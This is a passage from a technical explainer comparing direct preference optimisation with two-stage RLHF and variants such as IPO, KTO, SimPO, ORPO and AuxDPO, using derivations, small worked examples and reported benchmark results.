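−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each comparison therefore only requires two models to score two existing texts, without sampling new ones.

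Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form by subtracting a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy however poorly the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons, as long as a best fit with finite scores exists. Both results assume that the policy can take any form, an assumption that Gopalan and colleagues reject for real language models.

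### What a training step does

A DPO training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) · [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket raises the winner relative to the loser. The factor σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) is the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. It is one half at the start, when every implicit reward is zero. It approaches one if the model ranks the loser far above the winner, and zero if it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

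These weights also determine where training stops. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer A to B. When A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.10, each comparison that A won has a weight of 0.25 and each that B won has a weight of 0.75. Since 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75, the effects of the two groups cancel. Without the weights, A's wins would still outnumber B's and the policy would keep moving. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without them can make a language model degenerate.

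The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the winner's probability falls from 1% to 0.8% while the loser's falls from 1% to 0.2%. The loss falls because the ratio has risen from 1 to 4, but both responses have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the comparison. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, a training step on one pair would always make the winner more likely. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so making the loser less likely can also make a similar winner less likely. Gopalan and colleagues cite several studies that observed this.

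A fall in the probabilities of both the winner and the loser is not always bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses may be good or both may be poor. It would make sense to imitate both if they are good and to unlearn both if they are poor, but a comparison doesn't reveal which is the case.

In the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. In one task, the models completed film reviews with a positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers could therefore measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. DPO gained more than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. When the task was to summarise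 Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models had about 6 billion parameters.

### A general family of objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place DPO in a family called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Its members maximise

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

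where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Each choice of Ψ gives a different value to winning more often. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over μ in place of the reward.

If Ψ gives the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and Bradley–Terry holds, the average is r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for two-stage RLHF and DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO, with the average win rate P(y ≻ μ) as the score. Log-odds grow without limit as the win rate approaches 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Under IPO, both improvements count equally.

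We could train on the IPO objective with reinforcement learning, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive a loss that works directly on comparisons. Define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')).

This is how far training has moved the log-ratio of two responses away from the reference policy. In this notation, DPO's loss is −log σ(β h(w, l)). At IPO's optimum, every pair satisfies

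h(y, y') = [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)] / β.

A natural way to fit these equations is to minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. But the average win rates are unknown, because each record contains only one comparison. IPO therefore replaces the right-hand side with 1/β if y won and 0 if it lost.

For a single pair, this is the wrong target. Its expected value is P(y ≻ y')/β, which generally differs from the right-hand side above. The substitution works because h is a term for y minus a matching term for y'. If both responses are drawn independently from μ, each of these terms ends up multiplied only by that response's average win rate, and the two losses differ by a constant. Finally, each comparison can be used in both orders, with a target of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Averaging (h − 1/β)² and h² gives, up to another constant,

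(h(w, l) − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when that gap is 1/(2β) and rises if it grows further.

### An example with two responses

Suppose there are only two responses, y and y', and both the reference policy and μ give each a probability of one half. Suppose also that 80% of annotators prefer y to y' and that β is 0.1.

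DPO's implicit rewards must differ by log 4, so its optimal log-ratio is log 4 / 0.1, or about 13.9. This gives odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the policy almost never gives the answer that 20% of annotators prefer. For IPO, the average win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, because each response is compared with itself half the time. The log-ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and the policy gives the two answers about 95% and 5% of the time. The squared loss leads to the same result, because four fifths of the comparisons pull the log-ratio towards 5 and one fifth pull it towards −5, which averages to 3.

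| P(y ≻ y') | DPO log-ratio | DPO probability of y' | IPO log-ratio | IPO probability of y' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 1.0 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 0.0001% | 3.0 | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | practically 0 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0 | 5.0 | 0.7% |

Some of the gap comes from scale. With β = 0.46, DPO would also have a log-ratio of 3 at P = 0.80, but the log-ratio would reach 9.9 at P = 0.99 and diverge as P approached 1. This happens for any positive β, so the KL penalty has no effect on DPO's optimum when annotators are unanimous.

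Comparisons of a pair are often unanimous even when people disagree. If the true probability of preferring y is 0.8, three comparisons all favour y 51% of the time, and a pair with only one comparison is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison per pair and no cycle. DPO converged to always giving the top response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They argue that two-stage RLHF is less vulnerable to this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, though stopping training early has a similar effect.

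In another reported experiment, with four responses, DPO and IPO choose differently. IPO chooses a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chooses one that beats a single rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two. This probably results from uneven data or incomplete training rather than a general difference between the methods. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. IPO's choice has the higher average, at 0.69 against 0.50, so DPO's optimum would favour it too.

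IPO has its own weaknesses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but not the individual probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique if μ covers exactly the responses that π_ref can produce, and show that otherwise it may not be. If the data never include a third response, a policy can split its answers 95 to 5 between the first two, or give the third response 90% of the time and split the rest 95 to 5. Both policies have the same loss, under DPO as well as IPO.

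The derivation also requires the two responses to come independently from μ, but developers often choose pairs in other ways. For example, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024, *SimPO*) sampled five responses per prompt for some of their experiments and kept only the best and the worst. The squared loss can still be used on such data, but its optimum is no longer guaranteed to reflect average win rates.

### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

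Comparisons are costly to collect, while many products already receive approval or disapproval from users. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

With the default settings, the loss is

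1 − σ(r̂(y) − z) for a desirable response, and
1 − σ(z − r̂(y)) for an undesirable one.

Here r̂ is the same implicit reward as in DPO, so each response still has its own score. The reference point z is β times the current KL divergence from the reference policy. Computing it exactly would require sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. If the policy makes desirable responses more likely in a way that also increases the divergence, z rises with r̂ and the loss barely improves.

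DPO gives very surprising examples a large weight, while KTO gives them a small one. If DPO's implicit rewards rank the loser 5 units above the winner, the comparison has a weight of 0.99. In KTO, a desirable response whose implicit reward is 5 units below the reference point has a weight of 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25. This makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also fail to learn from difficult examples that are correctly labeled.

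KTO's optimum can also be extreme. Suppose 60% of annotators mark A as desirable, 40% mark B as desirable, and there are no other responses. If desirable and undesirable labels have equal weight, the average update always raises A relative to B. In theory, the policy ends up giving only A for any positive β, although real training stops earlier.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same data by splitting each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable response. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO.

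The KTO paper also tested whether the method benefits from having both responses in each pair. A Mistral 7B model trained with KTO on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time. The DPO model, trained on all the pairs, beat them 60.0% of the time. The 90% intervals of about 3.7 points either way overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can do without pairs than that it outperforms DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since applied KTO to language models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time.

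### SimPO and ORPO: no reference policy

DPO has to run a second model, the reference policy, or store its results. Meng and colleagues also object that DPO's implicit reward differs from what matters when the model generates text. A response can have a high implicit reward because it was extremely unlikely under the reference policy, and still be unlikely under the trained one. After DPO training, the winner had a higher average log-probability per token than the loser in only about half of the pairs in their training data.

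Their method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), uses this average as the score:

s(y) = (c/|y|) · log π(y),

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a scale factor. The loss is −log σ(s(w) − s(l) − γ), and the margin γ requires the winner to lead by more than a hair's breadth. Dividing by length matters because every additional token lowers a response's total log-probability. If a full draft has 120 tokens and a total of −120, and a short one has 20 tokens and a total of −24, the short draft has the higher total but the full draft has the higher average. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, the model produced longer, poorer responses.

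SimPO still scores each response, but it has no KL penalty. Unlike DPO, it therefore has no target defined by a trade-off between reward and distance from a reference policy. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point, and report that the divergence stayed low.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. When Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a small model only on the winning responses from a dialogue dataset, the losing responses became more likely too, because the model was learning the general style that both shared.

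Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a penalty to the imitation loss:

−log p(w) − λ log σ(log[odds(w)/odds(l)]), with odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)).

Here p(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If p is 0.6 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser, their odds are 1.5 and 1. The log-odds of p serve as a score for a single response, but the imitation term also pulls the policy towards the winning responses, however narrowly they won.

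Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The judge preferred them 6.35% of the time when the model was trained with ORPO and 0.78% of the time when it was trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The comparison may overstate ORPO's advantage, since the same DPO recipe applied to Llama 2 produced output that the researchers could not evaluate.

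Meng and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the same benchmark, using two versions of Mistral 7B. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Method | Training record | Score for a single response | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | Pair | β log(π/π_ref) | 15.1% | 26.8% |
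| IPO | Pair | Average win rate against μ | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | Single response | β log(π/π_ref) | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | Pair | Log-odds of p | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | Pair | Scaled average log-probability | 21.5% | 32.1% |

IPO's better-behaved optimum did not produce better answers here. KTO also ranked below DPO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO beat DPO on GSM8K with nearly the same starting model and the same preference dataset. The order of the methods evidently depends on the test, and each new method did well in its inventors' own experiments. Researchers have nevertheless built on SimPO; for example, *MDPO* (2025) adapts it to mathematical reasoning.

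### Contrastive preference learning: sequences of actions

The methods above treat a whole response as a single action. In robotics, and arguably in long conversations, a person judges a sequence of actions where each action affects what can happen next. The usual model assumes that people prefer the sequence with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward only for opening a drawer. It moves towards the handle in one clip and away from it in another. Both clips earn zero total reward, so the model predicts that people will choose each half the time, although most would surely prefer the first.

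*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people choose between sequences of actions based on regret, which is how much worse the actions are than those of an optimal policy. If the task is to reach a handle, for example, moving away from it has higher regret than moving toward it. On human preferences that the researchers collected, regret described people's choices better than total reward did and led to better policies.

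Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn the regret model into a training loss. The advantage A(s, a) of an action a in situation s measures how it compares with acting optimally from there, and the regret of a sequence is minus the sum of its advantages. If the objective includes a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy satisfies

A(s, a) = β log π*(a|s).

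The term β log π(a|s) can therefore replace the advantage, just as DPO replaces the reward with an expression in the policy. The probability that people prefer one sequence to another is σ of the first sequence's sum of these terms minus the second's, and training minimises −log of this probability for the preferred sequence. The sums can also discount later actions. When each sequence has one action and the reference policy is allowed to be non-uniform, this is the DPO loss.

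Hejna and colleagues' method still scores each action in each situation, and its theory still assumes that a single underlying reward determines people's preferences. They prove that the method finds the optimal policy for this reward, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model and a rich enough policy class. With limited data, several policies can have the same loss, including some that favour actions missing from the data, so the practical version adds a term to discourage favouring those actions. In simulated robot manipulation, the method matched methods based on reinforcement learning while training 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

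### DPO in the training of released models

Developers now often use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training with RLHF or a method such as DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks the result, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Preference training can cover qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether an email sounds polite.

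The book describes general practice and does not establish how many models released in 2025 and 2026 used DPO, or whether the leading commercial models did. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying texts that a model was trained on, describes how one family of open models was trained. The OLMo models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The final stage used mathematics problems and instructions whose fulfilment a program could check. For the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the developers used PPO in this stage. PPO needs an additional network to predict future reward during training, and the developers initialised that network from a reward model. A recipe that uses DPO for preferences and a program for rewards can therefore still include a separate reward model.

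## Is DPO as good as two-stage RLHF when one reward explains the preferences?

DPO and two-stage RLHF both reach the optimal policy if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly under a single true reward, the policy can take any form, and comparisons are unlimited. This follows from the derivation of DPO.

A policy with enough parameters can fit every pair exactly, so how often annotators compared each pair doesn't matter, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. A policy with too few parameters has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better, and DPO and RLHF make this trade-off differently.

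### DPO as a weighted projection

A restricted class of policies can express only some rewards as implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues describe these as a surface in the space of all rewards. A policy with d parameters gives a surface with at most d dimensions, while the whole space has one dimension for every possible response to every prompt. They prove that DPO, given unlimited comparisons, picks the point on the surface that minimises

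Σ n(y, y') · KL(P(y ≻ y') ‖ P̂(y ≻ y')).

Here n(y, y') is the number of times annotators compared the pair, P is the true preference probability, and P̂ is the probability that the implicit rewards predict. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface, giving more weight to errors on pairs that were compared more often. If the true reward lies on the surface, all the errors can be zero, so the counts are irrelevant.

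Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1's reward is one unit higher, so it wins 73% of the time. Their implicit rewards differ by βθ, so DPO matches this win rate by setting θ to 1/β. With β = 1, the probability of response 1 rises from 33% to 67%, and the probability of response 2, the best one, falls to 9%. The expected reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85.

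The table gives results for other mixes of comparisons. The last column is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, the objective that both methods are meant to maximise.

| Training | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1–3 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
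| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1–2 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 2–3 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF, any of these mixes | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

RLHF gives the same answer each time because its reward model, which is unrestricted here, recovers the true rewards from any of these mixes. The second stage then searches for the best θ. With an accurate reward model, this stage can't reduce the expected reward below the reference policy's, because the policy it finds scores at least as well on the objective and the reference policy incurs no penalty.

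Neither more data nor a better optimiser would help DPO in this example, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum. A developer could change the mix of comparisons, but nobody knows which mix would work for a real model, because that depends on the true rewards.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their repair on what the second stage of RLHF ignores. When β is large, the policy stays close to π_ref, and RLHF's change to the parameters depends on the reward only through the average

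E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)],

taken over responses from π_ref. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. One can therefore add a correction δ(y) to the implicit reward without changing RLHF's answer, provided that the average of δ(y) ∇ log π(y) is zero.

AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an adjustable correction, δ. It fits the comparisons with the sum of the implicit reward and δ, and a penalty keeps the average correction close to zero. The corrections absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts the policy.

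In the three-response example, the condition on the average means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same correction, while response 3 can have any correction. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5/β, which favours the best response regardless of the mix of comparisons.

The guarantee holds only for large β. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and exact RLHF gives −0.053. With β = 1, they give −0.5 and about −1.0, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far. Standard implementations use β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). How large β must be depends on the scale of the rewards, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover most practical training.

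AuxDPO nevertheless did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. It scored 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse at several subjects, including law (from 27.3% to 23.6%) and history (from 38.1% to 32.6%), while AuxDPO improved both. The gap was smaller when the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, with correct answers preferred to incorrect ones. DPO then scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback, IPO improved the ranking of correct over incorrect MMLU-Pro answers slightly more than AuxDPO did.

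These experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is designed to approximate. The extra variables could help for another reason, such as reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs.

### When the reward model is limited too

The three-response example favours RLHF by giving it a perfect reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) also considers reward models that cannot express the true reward. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judges each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

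| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods are optimal | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
| **Reward class does not contain it** | DPO is optimal; RLHF may do worse | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

One example covers both cases where only one class is too small. Let the true rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 be 12, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. Suppose a limited model must score response 3 halfway between responses 1 and 2.

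If this limit applies to the policy, the only way to make response 3 less likely is to favour one of the good responses over the other. Annotators like those two equally, so DPO favours neither and stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8.0. RLHF's learned reward rates response 3 as worthless and the other two as equally good, so RLHF can gain by favouring either good response. In Shi and colleagues' version, the policy can make one good response at most e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other. RLHF reaches that maximum, which reduces the probability of response 3 to 12% and gives a value of 9.9.

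If the limit applies to the reward model instead, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF has nothing to maximise and stays at 8.0. DPO with an unrestricted policy splits its answers between the two good responses and reaches 11.6.

When both classes are too small but express the same rewards, DPO solves the same fitting problem as RLHF's reward model, so the two methods reach the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both. It repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, obtains new preference labels for them, and trains on those. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and both models have the same limit. Standard DPO and RLHF give the first response 59% of the time, for a value of 15.6. Online DPO gives it 87% of the time, for a value of 20.3, because that response appears in more of the comparisons as the policy comes to favour it.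 Some of this advantage comes from the new labels, since RLHF here keeps a reward model fitted to the old ones.

New labels don't always help. In the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and a limited policy, online DPO also stays at the reference policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small, the method with the larger class won't necessarily do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a richer reward model ranks responses correctly but doubles the true differences between their rewards. RLHF then moves a severely restricted policy too far and does worse than DPO.

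Which case is most realistic? Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder job than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only scores finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token, and the value of a token depends on what is likely to follow it. For every token except the last, the quantity that DPO must learn is

q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)],

where the next token comes from π_ref. At the last token, q equals the reward. The policy must therefore learn a mixture of the reward and the reference model's habits. This may explain why developers can use fairly small reward models. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, had a policy with 175 billion parameters and a reward model with 6 billion.

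The argument suggests that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, which favours RLHF. However, a large policy may still be adequate, and a small reward model may still be wrong. Shi and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which needs new labels. RLHF did better when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. These results agree with the table, but the researchers imposed the limits themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which limits matter in ordinary training.

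### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Even if the reward and policy classes are both adequate, one method may need more data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assuming that the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons, the statistical error was of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Both methods also lose some reward because of the KL penalty, and this loss grows with β. Setting β to √(d_P/n) balances this loss against DPO's statistical error, and DPO's error becomes √(d_P/n). RLHF therefore has an advantage when the reward has fewer features than the policy, but none when the numbers are equal.

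Shi and colleagues found a gap even when the numbers are equal. In their construction, a response consists of two tokens, a and b, and the true reward is

r(a, b) = β · [w·ψ(a) + ψ₁(a, b)].

Here ψ(a) is a list of d features of the first token, ψ₁(a, b) is a single feature of the pair, and only k of the d weights in w are non-zero. Such a reward is called sparse. A reward model can exploit the sparsity by looking for a solution with few non-zero weights. But for the first token, DPO has to learn

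w·ψ(a) + log E[exp(ψ₁(a, b))],

where b comes from π_ref. The second term is the value of what the reference policy is likely to write next. In the construction it involves all d features, so the sparsity disappears.

The error is the average squared mistake in the reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. It is of order k log d / n for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. The DPO bound applies to any way of fitting the policy, so a sparsity penalty would not help. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, k log d / n is 0.00007 and d/n is 0.001, which is about 14 times as large.

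The proof uses a very special construction in which responses have exactly two tokens and both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance. It does not extend directly to longer responses. The gap would vanish if a response were a single action with linear features, as in many theoretical papers.

The proof also depends on how the reward model finds the k features. The rate of k log d / n requires a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights, and enforcing it can mean searching a vast number of combinations. For a practical method that penalises the total size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of √(k log d / n). In the example this is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. This proven rate is also worse than DPO's wherever the lower bound for DPO applies, which requires n to be at least of order d². For smaller n, the practical method may well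 have an advantage, but these theorems don't prove it.

The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained reward model's features were enough for effective fine-tuning. With 4,096 features, d would then be only 1.6 to 2.9 times k log d, so constant factors could easily matter more than sparsity. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, separate reward models did outperform DPO's implicit rewards when both had few comparisons (1,000 to 9,000).

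### Coverage and new samples

The rates above depend on which responses annotators compared. RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, as Song and colleagues proved, because its second stage samples from the policy and applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy produces. The final policy must score at least as well as π_ref under the fitted reward, so

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ the gain in fitted reward.

If the fitted rewards lie within a range of 2 and β = 1, RLHF's optimal policy has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2. If π_ref gives response C once in a thousand times, a policy that gives C 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 5.9. RLHF's optimum therefore cannot be that policy, however wrong the reward model is about C within that range. DPO's loss does not impose this limit. If C never appears in the comparisons, the loss does not depend on how often the policy gives C.

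Gopalan and colleagues qualify this result in two ways. Song and colleagues show that a bad policy can fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one, but it is unclear whether DPO would choose it. Good coverage also does not guarantee that DPO succeeds. For example, when three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and the reference policy gives each a third of the time, no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference policy, but DPO can still favour the wrong one.

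Another way to reduce the need for coverage is to change the penalty. χ² preference optimisation, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The χ² divergence grows with the square of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), so it punishes large ratios much more heavily. The training loss is the same as DPO's, except that the implicit reward becomes

β · [π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

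Suppose noise raises a response's estimated reward by 5β, and the ratio would otherwise be 1. Ignoring the change in the normalising constant, the ratio can rise to e⁵, or about 148, with the KL penalty alone, but only to about 4.5 with the χ² term added. If rewards are bounded and the policy class is adequate, the method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. The drawback is that the χ² term also limits the probability of an excellent response that π_ref rarely gives.

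Online DPO can improve coverage as training proceeds. Kim and colleagues analysed a simple version, on-policy DPO, which trains on a new batch of comparisons in each round and keeps the original π_ref as the reference. They assumed the log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy.

Let C measure how poorly π_ref covers the optimal policy, and let R bound the distance between their parameters. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with R. To bring the parameters within ε of the optimum, any method that relies on comparisons of responses from π_ref needs at least about C/ε² of them. On-policy DPO needs about

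R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million comparisons for a fixed dataset and about 39,000 for on-policy DPO. They omit large constants, so they are more useful for comparing growth rates than for planning a dataset. Both approaches need about C comparisons before they learn much. After that, each round of on-policy DPO brings the policy closer to the optimum, which makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

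The lower bound for fixed datasets also applies to two-stage RLHF if its comparisons come from π_ref. RLHF samples new responses in its second stage but gets no new labels for them. The result therefore supports collecting new labels rather than preferring DPO to RLHF. Kim and colleagues also show that careful sampling can remove the dependence on C. If half of each batch comes from a distribution designed to make the comparisons informative about every feature, two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are enough, where d is the number of features.

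### Likelihood displacement

Because DPO's loss depends only on relative probabilities, training can make the preferred response less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Sometimes the probability of the preferred response should fall. In the email example, 75% of annotators prefer B to C, but the optimal policy gives B 23% of the time, down from 33%, because A is better than both. RLHF would lower the probability of B by the same amount.

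DPO can fail by moving probability to a response that nobody prefers. Suppose a policy's only adjustable parameter, θ, controls how detailed its emails are. A two-line draft has a detail level of 0, a normal draft 1 and a rambling one 3. The probability of each is proportional to e^(θ × detail), and all three start at 33%. Annotators compare only the two-line and normal drafts, and 75% prefer the normal one. With β = 1, DPO fits this rate by setting e^θ = 3, which gives the drafts weights of 1, 3 and 27. The probability of the normal draft falls to 10%, while that of the rambling one, which no annotator has seen, rises to 87%.

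A separate reward model can make the same error. If it measured only the level of detail, it would also give the rambling draft the highest score. RLHF avoids the error if the reward model can detect rambling and the data include some examples of it.

Most earlier work on displacement studied individual training steps. Gopalan and colleagues study the minimum of the loss, so the failures they find do not depend on the optimiser. They describe their example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 as more extreme than ordinary displacement, because the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. In ordinary displacement, the probabilities of the two responses in a pair rise or fall together, and the gap between them still widens in favour of the better one.

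A variant called DPO-Positive applies a direct remedy by penalising the model whenever the winner's probability falls below its reference value. When Gopalan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MMLU-Pro, DPO-Positive scored 32.6%, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 39.3% for AuxDPO. In the email example, though, the optimal policy requires B's probability to fall, and the penalty would resist that.

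### Losses with a margin

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that a low DPO loss gives no useful general guarantee that a model ranks most pairs correctly if the model, like a neural network, gives almost equal scores to some pairs of responses.

The proof uses a single pair of nearly synonymous responses. Suppose everyone prefers the first, but no model in the class can make the two scores differ by more than 0.01. The best model has a loss of 0.688. A model that scores both responses equally fails to rank them, yet its loss is 0.693, just 0.005 higher. This gap in loss shrinks towards zero as the responses become more alike, so a loss close to the lowest achievable doesn't guarantee that a model ranks the pair correctly.

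The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss is minimised to zero. This cannot happen with DPO's loss if "zero" refers to the loss itself, because every misranked comparison has a loss of at least log 2 (0.693). A model with an average loss of 0.07 therefore misranks at most about 10% of comparisons. The theorem is about the excess over the best achievable loss, under the worst possible distribution of pairs. If a single reward explains the preferences, near-synonyms usually have similar rewards, and confusing them does little harm.

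Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by adding a margin γ, so that the loss becomes

−log σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l) − γ),

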